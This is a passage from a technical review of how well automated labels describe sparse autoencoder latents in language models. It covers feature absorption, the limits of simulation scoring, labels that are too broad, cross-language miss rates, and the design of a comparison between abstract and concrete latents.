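### Features split over several latents

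Training can also distribute one feature over several latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that is active on most words starting with "s" but silent on "short". A latent for the word "short" had absorbed the missing information. When the researchers deleted this second latent, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. After they removed the part of the latent's direction that represents "starts with s", deleting it no longer had a significant effect.

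Absorption happens because it reduces the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with s" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both features have an activation of 1. Two separate latents would incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The sum of the two vectors has length √2, so a single latent pointing in that direction can rebuild it with a penalty of about 1.41. The "starts with s" latent can then stay off for "short". In a simulation with four artificial features, Chanin and colleagues found that the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature was changed to occur only together with another.

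A single exception would hardly affect a latent's score, because few test passages would involve it. Many exceptions would lower the score more, because the latent's label would lead the scorer to expect activity where there is none. Abstract features could be especially prone to this, because a general idea such as "error in code" has many specific cases that might have their own latents. This is a conjecture, since the measurements cover only first letters.

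A different kind of splitting occurs when a feature needs more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 small represents the days of the week as points around a circle, in order. An SAE would need activations of 0.71 on each of two perpendicular directions to rebuild a point halfway between them, for a total penalty of 1.41. A latent pointing straight at that point would reduce the penalty to 1, so training favours many latents around the circle. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use such circles to calculate with days and months.

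Splitting wouldn't necessarily lower scores here, because each part of the circle has a name, such as "Tuesday". It could lower them for a feature with a similar structure but no named parts, such as a continuous range of tones from formal to mocking, because each latent might cover a segment that no short phrase describes.

If an SAE could divide features in several equally good ways, different training runs should produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Two SAEs for a feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of them. For a smaller dictionary in Pythia 160M, the overlap was 42%. Latents that appeared in more runs had higher detection scores on average, as one would expect if unstable latents were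 arbitrary fragments. But some latents without a match in the other run also scored high. One that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865. A latent can therefore be easy to label even if another run would have divided the same activations differently.

The set of active latents also depends on context. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the latents active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's latents, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents could still be detected at an earlier layer. Most of those had dropped to around the activation threshold at the noun, so the model had apparently not suppressed them.

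Absorption alone doesn't explain these losses, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption had similar losses. Bolik and colleagues think interference alone is also unlikely to explain them. The lost latents scored slightly lower than those that stayed active. The researchers suggest that the lost latents may take part in more distributed or context-dependent computations, but they call the evidence weak.

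### Whether abstract latents are more diffuse than concrete ones

This evidence shows that latents in general can be broad, mixed or split, and many of the clearest cases involve particular words and letters. Diffuseness could explain the moderate scores of abstract latents only if they were more diffuse than concrete latents in the same layer, and most of the evidence doesn't compare the two.

Comparisons between layers don't fill this gap. Chanin and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in how absorption varies with depth, although their method works only up to layer 17 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between training runs was almost constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest and last ones. One would expect the opposite if middle-layer features were unusually fragmented. Bolik and colleagues found that the losses from adding adjectives often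 grew with depth.

The closest thing to a comparison within one layer is the contrast between slow and fast latents. Luo and colleagues found that fast latents detect local patterns, while slow ones accumulate context. But slow latents aren't necessarily abstract. A latent for French text could stay active for pages while responding only to spelling. Abstract latents may not be slow either, since the addition latent in Claude 3 Sonnet can activate on a single function name.

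## Whether abstract concepts are hard to verify by simulating activations

An abstract latent might have a precise meaning and a correct label, yet score only moderately because simulation is a poor way to test the label. The simulator has to predict whether the concept is present, which tokens the latent is active on, and how strongly. These are easy to predict for a latent that responds to the word "bridge", because the simulator can look for the word and give it the same value each time.

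The code-error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is harder to simulate, although "errors in code" seems to be a correct label for it. The simulator first has to detect the error, which can mean determining what the program does. For example, one input that activates the latent tells a function to repeat a message −1 times, with every word spelled correctly. The simulator then has to predict which tokens activate the latent, and the label would fit activity on the faulty number, at the end of the line, or on everything that follows. Templeton and colleagues found that the latent is active almost continuously when the code contains a misspelt variable, which does not follow from the label. The simulator also has to predict whether dividing by zero activates the latent more strongly than a misspelling does.

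### Recognizing the concept

If scores are limited by how well the simulator recognizes a concept, a more capable simulator should score higher with the same explanations. Paulo and colleagues tested this by giving three models the same explanations of Gemma 2 9B latents. The table shows median scores.

| Model doing the scoring | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
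| Llama 70B | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Simulation scores rose with each stronger model, whereas fuzzing and detection scores stopped improving at Llama 70B. The simulator's ability therefore still limited simulation scores when it no longer limited scores on the yes-or-no tests. The effect is modest and comes from only about 100 latents. Detection tests little besides recognition, and Claude was no better at detection than Llama 70B, so Claude's advantage in simulation probably came from predicting where a latent was active or how strongly.

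In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a larger difference between simulators on 49 latents from GPT-2 small. With the same labels and text, Llama 3.1 8B had an average correlation of 0.194, while Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, had 0.331. When Chen shuffled the labels among the latents, both fell to 0.02 or less, so both simulators were using the labels. Jev answered a separate question about each token, while Llama made all its predictions at once, so the difference in scores may not come from the models alone.

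In another comparison, recognition seems to have mattered more. Chen gave Jev explanations of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, which OpenAI had tested using GPT-4 as the simulator. Jev averaged 0.197 and GPT-4 averaged 0.160. Of the 0.037 difference, about 0.027 came from predicting which passages were more active, and only 0.010 from predicting which tokens were more active within a passage. Jev had no detectable lead when Chen compared only the rank order of the activations, so its higher score isn't strong evidence that it is a better simulator.

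Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI's simulators also improved with size but had not reached human performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so current models may recognize concepts that it missed. None of these studies compares abstract latents with concrete ones, which is a more serious gap for the argument about abstraction. If abstract concepts are harder to recognize, a stronger simulator should raise their scores the most.

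### Placing the activity on the right token

A simulator can recognize a concept perfectly and still get a low score. Suppose a test has two ten-token passages of code, one with an error and one without. The simulator correctly identifies the passage with the error but not the tokens where the latent is active, so it predicts the same positive value for all ten tokens of that passage and 0 for the other passage. If the latent is equally active on k of those ten tokens and inactive everywhere else, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is √(k / (20 − k)).

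| Active tokens in the faulty passage | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.00 |

A detection scorer with the same knowledge would classify both passages correctly in every case. The example also shows that activity spread over many tokens can raise a correct label's score, while activity that is hard to place can lower it. If a latent is active throughout the passage, the simulator doesn't need to work out where it is active.

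Chen uses a formula that separates the two skills:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The first term is the part of the score that comes from variation within passages, where r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average. The second term comes from differences between passages, where r_b is the correlation between their true and predicted averages. The quantity η² is the share of the variation in the true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. In the example, the predictions don't vary within a passage, so η̂ is 1 and the first term is zero. The simulator ranks the two passages correctly, so r_b is 1 and the score is η.

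Chen's test on GPT-2 small used windows of 64 tokens, about half of them chosen at random and the others cut so that the latent's peak could fall anywhere in the window. Of Jev's score of 0.331, 0.285 came from within windows and 0.045 from between them, so most of the score depended on placing activation on the right tokens within each window. A simulator given only each window's true average activation would have scored 0.166. For OpenAI's 400 neurons, the averages alone would have given a score of 0.288, well above GPT-4's score.

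The correlations between scores in Gemma 2 9B also suggest that placement matters, because simulation agrees much better with fuzzing than with detection, which ignores position. Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 latents with both Llama 70B and Claude as the simulator. Switching from Llama to Claude raised simulation's correlation with fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75 and its correlation with detection from 0.31 to 0.38. Llama, the weaker simulator, had probably added some noise, but simulation still agreed much better with fuzzing when Claude was used.

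Paulo and colleagues compared the simulation and embedding scores of two latents from the same model. The comparison shows how much placement can make the two scores differ. The embedding score measures how well a small model can pick out the activating passages by their similarity to the label, and guessing gives a score of 0.5.

- **Movement or progression (layer 16):** The embedding score was 0.74 but the simulation score was only 0.04. In a passage about closing down in three months, the latent was active in "to close down". The simulator instead marked "waited" and the "to" in "waited for Mr. Smith to speak".
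- **"Plus" (layer 24):** The simulation score was 0.73 but the embedding score was only 0.43. The label describes logical operators and conjunctions, and the simulator correctly marked the word "plus" in sentences about installation costs and potato bread. The sentences themselves have little in common with the label.

The second label sounds more abstract than the first, but you can find all its examples by looking for a joining word. The first label describes the general content of the passages without identifying the tokens. The researchers chose these individual cases to illustrate disagreement, so the cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

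### Guessing the strength

Mispredicting how strongly a latent activates usually lowers a simulator's score less than mispredicting which tokens it activates on. Suppose that a latent is active on 3 of 20 tokens, with activations of 8, 2 and 2. A simulator that marks the right three tokens but gives them equal values scores 0.79. If it instead predicts 2, 8 and 2, making the wrong token the strongest, it scores 0.44. A simulator that can't predict strength therefore scores better if it gives all the tokens it marks the same value.

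Fuzzing and detection avoid this difficulty by ignoring activation strength, but for some latents strength is part of the meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests this with 80 artificial features that have strong, weak and zero activations and whose correct explanations are known in advance. The researchers compared each correct explanation with one that swapped the strong and weak cases. A scoring method that accounts for strength gave the correct explanation the higher score more often than detection did, by 42 percentage points, and more often than a version of fuzzing did, by 76 points. Ties received partial credit.

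A latent for sarcasm might similarly be more active the more sarcastic a passage is. Detection could give a high score to a label that got this relationship backwards, whereas simulation would penalize it. So although simulation may score some abstract labels too low, replacing it with a yes-or-no test like detection would leave some mistakes undetected.

### Agreement with human ratings and between repeated tests

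The human ratings that Paulo and colleagues collected for 81 latents are one possible check on whether simulation misjudges good labels. The raters judged about 700 passages, at least five per latent, on a scale from 1, for an explanation unrelated to the text, to 4, for one that described the activation of the tokens. Their ratings agreed best with fuzzing (0.69) and about equally well with simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

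People tended to give higher ratings to labels with higher simulation scores. These figures give no reason to think that detection is closer to human judgement, and even fuzzing's lead is uncertain, since with only 81 latents a correlation of 0.60 has a sampling error of roughly 0.07. They also don't show whether simulation is unfair to abstract latents, because the researchers didn't report those separately. The raters also had an easier task than a simulator, because they judged whether an explanation fitted activity that had already occurred and didn't have to predict where it would occur.

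A score can also disagree with human ratings because the score itself is unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested SAEs from one layer each of Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. For each change, they calculated the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

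The variance within a latent measures how much its score changes from one version of the test to another. An ICC near 1 means latents mostly keep their scores, and an ICC near 0 means a latent's score in one version barely predicts its score in another. The table gives the range over the two models.

| What the researchers changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.24 to 0.27 |
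| Model that wrote the label | 0.44 to 0.57 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.13 to 0.30 |
| Random choice of passages | −0.05 to −0.02 | 0.07 to 0.18 | 0.16 to 0.35 |

Rewording a label hardly affected simulation scores, which suggests that simulators respond to a label's meaning rather than its phrasing. But choosing new passages changed the scores so much that latents didn't keep their rankings at all. A moderate simulation score for a single abstract latent could therefore be due to the choice of passages. Average scores were much more stable, so the choice of passages doesn't explain moderate averages.

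The instability also makes the agreement between scores harder to interpret. If Paulo and colleagues used the same passages for simulation and fuzzing, an unusually easy set would have raised a latent's scores on both tests, and their close agreement would partly reflect the choice of passages.

Fuzzing has another weakness, which Chen found in test runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents. Inactive passages had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, and active ones had 1.9. A rule based on the number of marks in the inactive passages, without the label, had an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the label. The models don't seem to have used this clue, because one of them, Llama 70B, scored almost exactly the same after Chen removed it. Still, a high fuzzing score on such data doesn't prove that the label is informative.

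### Latents that are easier to describe by their output

Some latents score poorly because their effect on the output is easier to describe than the text that activates them. This is true of output features such as the "reputation" latent mentioned earlier, which comes from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B and has a detection score of only 0.6. It tends to be active where a word about reputation is likely to come next, and many different kinds of text can lead up to such a word. Its effect can be described in one word, but to predict its activity, a simulator would have to reproduce much of the computation Gemma uses to predict the next word.

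To test descriptions of this kind, Paulo and colleagues developed an intervention score. They let the model continue a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the latent's activation increased. Another language model then reads each continuation and estimates how probable the label is as a description of what the text has more of. The score is the average increase in the logarithm of that probability:

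S = average over prompts of [log p(label | text with the intervention) − log p(label | normal text)]

If the label "reputation" has a probability of 4% after the altered text and 1% after the normal text, that prompt contributes ln 4, or about 1.39. The prompt would contribute 0 if the two probabilities were equal.

A strong enough intervention could make any latent look interpretable, for example by forcing the model to repeat a single word. The researchers therefore compared latents at equal intervention strengths, measured by how far the intervention shifted the model's next-token probabilities. They generated labels from the tokens whose probabilities rose the most, without using a description of the activating text. As a check, they also scored random directions and latents paired with other latents' labels, and both did worse than real latents with their own labels.

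At layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Latents whose activating text was hard to describe tended to have effects that were somewhat easier to describe. This suggests that some low fuzzing scores reflect the choice of test, but the relationship is weak and layer 32 is about three-quarters of the way through the model. Intervention scores were low throughout the early layers and rose with depth, probably because later layers are closer to the output. In the last layer, the two scores again had little correlation, and the reason is unclear. Output features are therefore a better explanation for low fuzzing scores in late layers than in middle layers.

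Later studies confirm that what activates a latent can differ from its effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives latents separate input and output scores. Latents with high output scores steered Gemma 2 models much more effectively, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the intended concept.

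Liu and colleagues examined 215 latents in Gemma 2 2B for which they had good descriptions of both the text that activates the latent and the output it promotes. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29% of the latents, and different but related concepts for 64%. For example, one latent in layer 12 responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. The researchers found no clear connection for the remaining 7%. One of these latents responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". However, all 215 passed a test of their activating text, so a difference between what activates a latent and what it promotes doesn't by itself make the latent hard to predict.

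### What happens when an agent revises the label

If no short label could capture the pattern of a latent's activity, spending more effort on the label would help little. Liu and colleagues' agent can be used to test this because it revises labels over several rounds. It labels the text that activates a latent, describes the latent's effect on the output, and explains how the two are connected, then revises whichever of the three fails its test.

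A language model gives the connection a "functional score" from 1 to 5. A score of 2 means the evidence contradicts the proposed connection, 3 means the connection is plausible but weakly supported, and 4 means examples from both ends clearly support it. The table shows averages for 50 latents per layer and the share of latents that passed all three tests.

| Layer (of 26) | Functional score, first | Functional score, revised | Passed all tests, first | Passed all tests, revised |
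|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.92 | 3.94 | 10% | 84% |
| 6 | 2.72 | 3.86 | 6% | 74% |
| 12 | 2.94 | 3.92 | 6% | 74% |
| 18 | 2.62 | 3.94 | 4% | 78% |
| 24 | 3.68 | 4.28 | 14% | 90% |

The largest gain was at layer 18, where the researchers found many latents with complex meanings. Revision changed only the descriptions, so many of the low first scores must have come from poor descriptions. This is evidence against the idea that the latents were too diffuse to describe. Revision took about three rounds on average, and only 8 of the 250 latents reached the limit of ten.

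One latent from layer 18 has a clear pattern that can be missed at first because it depends on context. The agent tried nearly all of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens one at a time, and none activated the latent. When it put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated it, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The agent's final description passed every test of which text should and shouldn't activate the latent.

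The functional scores seem reasonably sound. Two researchers rated 40 of the explanations without seeing the scores, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the scores. A second language model agreed with the first on 80% of decisions about whether an explanation passed. But the functional score measures how well an explanation connects a latent's input and output, not how well anyone can predict its activations, so some of the gain could come from better descriptions of the output.

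The scores for activating text, reported in the section on scoring, are more relevant to prediction, and they also improved. At layer 18, the share of near-miss prompts that correctly left the latent inactive rose from 75% to 91%. On a comparable set of 100 latents, the agent scored 91% overall for activating text, compared with 78% for *SAGE* (2025), an earlier agent that also tests and revises its explanations. In 2023, OpenAI found that simulation scores for neurons rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanations to fit the results. This evidence is more direct because it concerns predicting activations, though for neurons rather than SAE latents.

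Revision can also raise a score without capturing the whole latent. When too few of its test prompts activate the latent, Liu and colleagues' agent may narrow the description and write new prompts to match. If a latent responds to ten unrelated topics, a description of just one could pass, because every prompt about that topic would activate the latent and prompts just outside it might not. The agent also keeps the round that scores best on the same tests, which favours lucky results. Scores improved about as much at layer 0, where many latents are concrete, as at layer 12. The results therefore show that diffuseness does not fully explain the low first scores, but some latents with revised descriptions may still be diffuse.

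To test whether a latent is active on all text that matches its description, researchers need a representative sample of that text. They can find Arabic script by searching for its characters. For sarcasm or inner conflict, they have to decide what counts and then find or write examples, and the ones that come to mind may not be typical. Templeton and colleagues said in 2024 that they found this harder to test than whether the text that activates a latent matches its description, and that the problem "gets harder the more abstract the features are". Prompts written by a language model make the test practical on a large scale, but they don't guarantee a representative sample.

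### When a label that fails to predict is simply wrong

The argument that simulation is too hard could be used to excuse any bad label. If the label "errors in code" doesn't help a simulator predict a latent's activity, the problem may be the simulator, but it may also be the label. For example, the latent might respond only to errors that stop a program from running. It would then be inactive on every token of a program that runs but subtracts where it should add. A simulator that was better at locating activity would still get this program wrong, because the label implies that the latent is active somewhere in it.

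*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues) applies a strict standard that would expose such a label. It interprets an explanation as the claim that a neuron is active on all text that refers to a concept and on no other text. It also tests whether the neuron has the causal role that the explanation implies. Even the most confident of GPT-4's explanations for GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates and little or no causal effect. Neurons are often harder to describe than SAE latents, so the error rates may not apply to latents. But the result shows that even confident explanations need testing, and that simulation can be too lenient as well as too strict.

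*FADE* (2025) similarly finds that methods relying on a single measure, such as simulation, often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. Comparing several measures helps show whether a low simulation score reflects a bad label or the difficulty of simulating activations. If a label does well on detection but badly on simulation, it probably identifies the right kind of passage, and the difficulty of predicting where and how strongly the latent activates is a reasonable explanation for the low score. If the label also fails detection, it is hard to defend unless the latent is an output feature or the scorer can't recognize the concept. OpenAI also suggested that a unit may represent a single concept that people have no word for. Its label would then be wrong or incomplete however well the test worked, even though the unit would be neither diffuse nor mixed.

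## Labels that claim more than the feature does, and tests that separate the causes

A label can name a wider concept than the latent tracks, even when the latent responds to something precise and the scoring works properly. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to write better labels, gives an example. Neuronpedia described one latent as responding to web development instructions, but texts generated to fit that label didn't activate it at all. The latent responds to code in the Dart programming language, and texts generated from that narrower description activated it strongly.

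This latent has a short, accurate label, so it isn't diffuse. Simulation isn't the cause of the errors either, because even a perfect simulator would make wrong predictions from the broad label.

### Why ordinary scores miss labels that are too wide

As the label "the word 'stop'" illustrated, ordinary tests seldom include text that fits a wide label but doesn't activate the latent. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on "2000" but not on "2001", with the label "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five of the neuron's strongest passages and five random ones. If a share q of all passages contain "2001", the probability that the test includes one at random is:

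1 − (1 − q)⁵

For q = 0.001, this is about 0.005, so the label would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. If half of the test passages contained "2000" and half "2001", the neuron would be active on only half of the text that fits its label.

Huang and colleagues built tests of this second kind for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall averaged 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". Among these labels, higher simulation scores didn't go with better precision and recall (the correlation was −0.1).

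Low precision can also occur because the latent fails to activate where it should. If a latent for words that start with "s" did not activate on "short", even the best brief label would look too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two problems by testing latents without using their labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asked it for ten similar ones, and measured how many of the new passages activated the latent. Of the latents they tested in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 had labels with detection-type scores of at least 0.9, and 82 of these (6%) activated on no more than half of the new passages.

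Human judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples, so the generated text doesn't seem to be at fault. These latents have exceptions that neither the examples nor a label based on them would reveal. In early trials, Tian and colleagues also gave the language model each latent's automatic label, and its passages then activated the latents less often. Based on the samples they read, they attribute this to labels that are too general. The two methods can be combined to test a label, which is too broad if the latent activates on new text that resembles its examples but not on new text that fits the label.

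A broad label can also fit many latents. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports roughly 100 latents labeled "plural nouns". Each may respond to a narrower set of plurals, but if they behave alike on the test passages, they get the same detection score.

### Labels tested in Serbian

A label such as "Olympic athletes" implies that the latent responds to Olympic athletes in any language. Karne tested this on Gemma 3 27B with the 300 sentences from the overlap comparisons, and chose latents in three steps:

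1. At layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, Karne looked for latents that were active at the last token of both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. The two differ in script, language and wording, so a latent active on both probably tracks their meaning.
2. Karne took each latent's label from Neuronpedia, where Claude Sonnet had written it.
3. Another language model sorted the labels, and Karne discarded the third of them that didn't simply describe content. Most of these described spelling, formatting or particular tokens.

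This left 6,843 pairs of a latent and a sentence. Karne then checked whether each latent was also active on other versions of its sentence. For version c, the miss rate is:

MR(c) = (1 / |P|) Σ 1[i ∉ F(s_c)]

The sum runs over every latent-sentence pair (i, s) in the layer's pool P. F(s_c) is the set of latents active at the last token of version c of the sentence, and the bracket equals 1 if latent i is not in that set. At layer 16, for example, the pool had 1,072 pairs. In 223 of them, the latent was inactive on the Serbian sentence in Latin letters, a miss rate of 20.8%.

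| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Serbian average | Cyrillic / Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 21.0% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 21.5% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 24.1% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 30.1% | 1.35 |

In deeper layers, the latents were more reliable on reworded English and less reliable on Serbian. By layer 53, they missed Serbian about four times as often as English. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the latents were chosen for being active on another wording of the same sentence in English and in Russian. Comparing Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin script avoids this problem, since Karne used neither version to choose latents. The latents missed both versions at practically the same rate at layer 16, but at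 layer 53 they missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). Both versions contain the same words in the same order, so the difference can't come from the meaning.

A latent in layer 40 labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian in Latin letters, but not in Serbian in Cyrillic. A researcher couldn't tell this from the label. Labels by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave almost the same ratios, so the failures don't depend on which model wrote the labels. Karne suspects that the latents work best on the written forms that were most common in the model's training data. English accounts for 40% to 45% of pages in a large public crawl of the web, Russian for 6% to 7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and most Serbian text online seems to be in Latin letters. The order of the miss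 rates fits this explanation, but the study didn't vary the training data.

A miss isn't always evidence against the label. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the latent's strongest examples. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other cases, the latent had been active on English and Russian versions of a sentence that the label didn't cover. In one published example, a latent labelled "historical events" was active on a sentence about a photographer who died in hospital. So the same label can leave out some of what activates a latent in English and also cover Serbian sentences that don't activate it.

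The study covers only 300 sentences in three languages, two of them closely related. It records activity only at the last token, so a latent that counts as missing may be active earlier in the sentence. A related, more general latent may also be active in its place, in which case the model still represents the content. The same pattern appeared in the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but Karne didn't test labels in other model families.

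These results don't show a problem specific to the middle layers. Serbian misses were more common at layer 53 than at layers 31 and 40, which lie in the central third. Failures in Serbian also wouldn't lower a score based on English text. A label can explain moderate scores on an English test only if it is too broad within English.

### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations for a moderate score predict different results when researchers change the test.

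| Change to the test | The latent is diffuse | The label is right but hard to simulate | The label is too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a stronger simulator | Little change | Score rises | Little change, or a fall |
| Lengthen the passages | Score rises if the relevant words had been cut off | Little change, unless the concept needs more context | Little change |
| Report precision and recall separately | A narrow label has low recall, a vague one low precision | Both are high for passages and lower for tokens | High recall, low precision |
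| Add near-miss passages | Precision falls, and a new label recovers little | Detection score barely changes | Precision falls, and a narrower label recovers it |
| Translate the text | Similar score in each language | Latent stays active; score falls only if the simulator is weaker in that language | Latent may be silent where the concept is present |

A stronger simulator could lower the score of a wide label because it would detect more of the text that fits the label, including text that leaves the latent inactive. The predictions assume that each latent has only one of these problems, but a latent can have several at once. Low precision alone can't distinguish a wide label from a latent with exceptions, so Tian and colleagues' test is a useful addition.

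Researchers have tried all five changes in some form. Stronger simulators modestly raised Paulo and colleagues' simulation scores, which supports the second explanation, but longer passages made no significant difference. Huang and colleagues separated precision from recall for neurons, and Liu and colleagues came close to doing so for SAEs in their tests of 250 latents. Outside layer 0, some prompts that fitted a first label failed to activate the latent, which is consistent with some labels being too broad. A larger share of the prompts just outside the label did activate it, so many labels also left something out.

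Passages that fall just outside a label reveal what the label leaves out. Showing that a label is too broad requires passages that fit it, or nearly fit it, but don't activate the latent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for such passages by taking text where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. It uses up to 50 of them per latent, along with 50 random inactive passages. The study compares latents whose removal does the most damage with a random sample, so it doesn't show whether abstract latents lose more than concrete ones. Of these studies, only Karne's used translation, and it measured activity rather than explanation scores.

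Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, combine automatic scores with human judgement to find out why a label fails. Three language models label each latent, and three measures score the labels. A researcher first looks for pairs of latents that divide one concept arbitrarily, then decides whether the labels of the remaining latents are adequate. For each latent with inadequate labels, the researcher decides whether the labels missed a surface pattern, missed something about the context, or had no coherent pattern to describe. A classifier trained on these decisions extends them to the rest of the dictionary (16,384 latents in the case study). The system separates faults in the SAE from faults in the labels, but it has no category for a correct label that the test scores too low. It also treats agreement between labels as a sign of reliability, although models can agree on a label that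 is too wide. Karne's two labelling models roughly agreed on "Olympic athletes" for one latent, and they agreed on "diseases and conditions" for another latent that missed a Serbian sentence.

### Matching abstract latents with concrete ones

To explain why abstract latents in particular score moderately, a study would also have to run these tests on concrete latents. The two groups should come from the same layer and activate about equally often.

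Karne's results for layer 16 show why frequency matters. Before Karne discarded any labels, the pool had 4,777 pairs from 437 latents. The 287 latents with content labels accounted for 1,072 pairs, or about 4 each, and the other 150 latents for 3,705, or about 25 each. The miss rate for Serbian in Latin letters was 20.8% for the content pairs and 14.4% for the whole pool, which implies 12.6% for the other pairs. This difference may come entirely from frequency, rather than from content labels being less reliable than labels for punctuation or formatting, because a latent that is active at the end of most sentences will seldom miss one, whatever its label.

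The choice of frequency range can also affect the result. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested whether latents from a model that predicts protein structure are easier to interpret if they reappear in separately trained SAEs. They found no effect with their first sampling method, but a large one with a second, which was limited to latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency. A comparison of abstract and concrete latents should therefore cover several frequency ranges, chosen in advance.

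Their study also shows that a test of context can end up testing surface form instead. A language model had to pick out the one protein fragment that didn't activate a latent. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were marked got 36% correct, slightly more than the model's 34%. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using inactive examples with the same amino acids as the active ones. For text, this would mean inactive passages that contain the same words with a different meaning. They also tested each part of a label separately, which revealed a difference that a single score for the whole label would have hidden. All 17 labels named the right amino acid, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about context passed.

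Researchers also need to choose the abstract latents without using their labels. Otherwise, a concrete latent with a label that is too broad would end up in the abstract group and lower that group's average. They could instead sort the latents with a measure such as the one Lin and colleagues propose, which is accurate enough for large groups.

The labelling model, the scorer and the procedure for choosing passages should be the same for both groups, because van der Ben and colleagues found that changing them can change the scores substantially. The study should also report how many latents it left out. To obtain 250 active latents for each version of their test, van der Ben and colleagues drew 300 at random from Pythia's SAE but 2,000 from Apertus's. If abstract latents activate less often than concrete ones, a filter like this would remove more of them.

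Another control is to repeat the comparison on an SAE that has learned less. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept part of an SAE close to its random starting values during training. Labels for 200 of this SAE's latents scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE, and many of the best-scoring latents seemed to represent abstract concepts. A high score for an apparently abstract latent is therefore weak evidence that training found a feature of the model.

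If fuzzing scores have a standard deviation of 0.14, as they seem to in Gemma 2 9B, a study would need about 340 latents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 at the usual 5% significance level. None of the studies described here has made this matched comparison.

### Describing whole activations in words

A natural language autoencoder describes an entire activation vector in a few short passages of text, instead of labelling latents one by one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version in which one copy of the language model turns the vector into a description and a second, shortened copy turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the two copies when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The rebuilt vectors explained 60%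 to 80% of the variance in models including Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions often contain false statements, and the rate of these stayed roughly flat during training. Like labels, the descriptions are more reliable about themes than about details. For example, the description for a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to themes and to claims that recur at several tokens.

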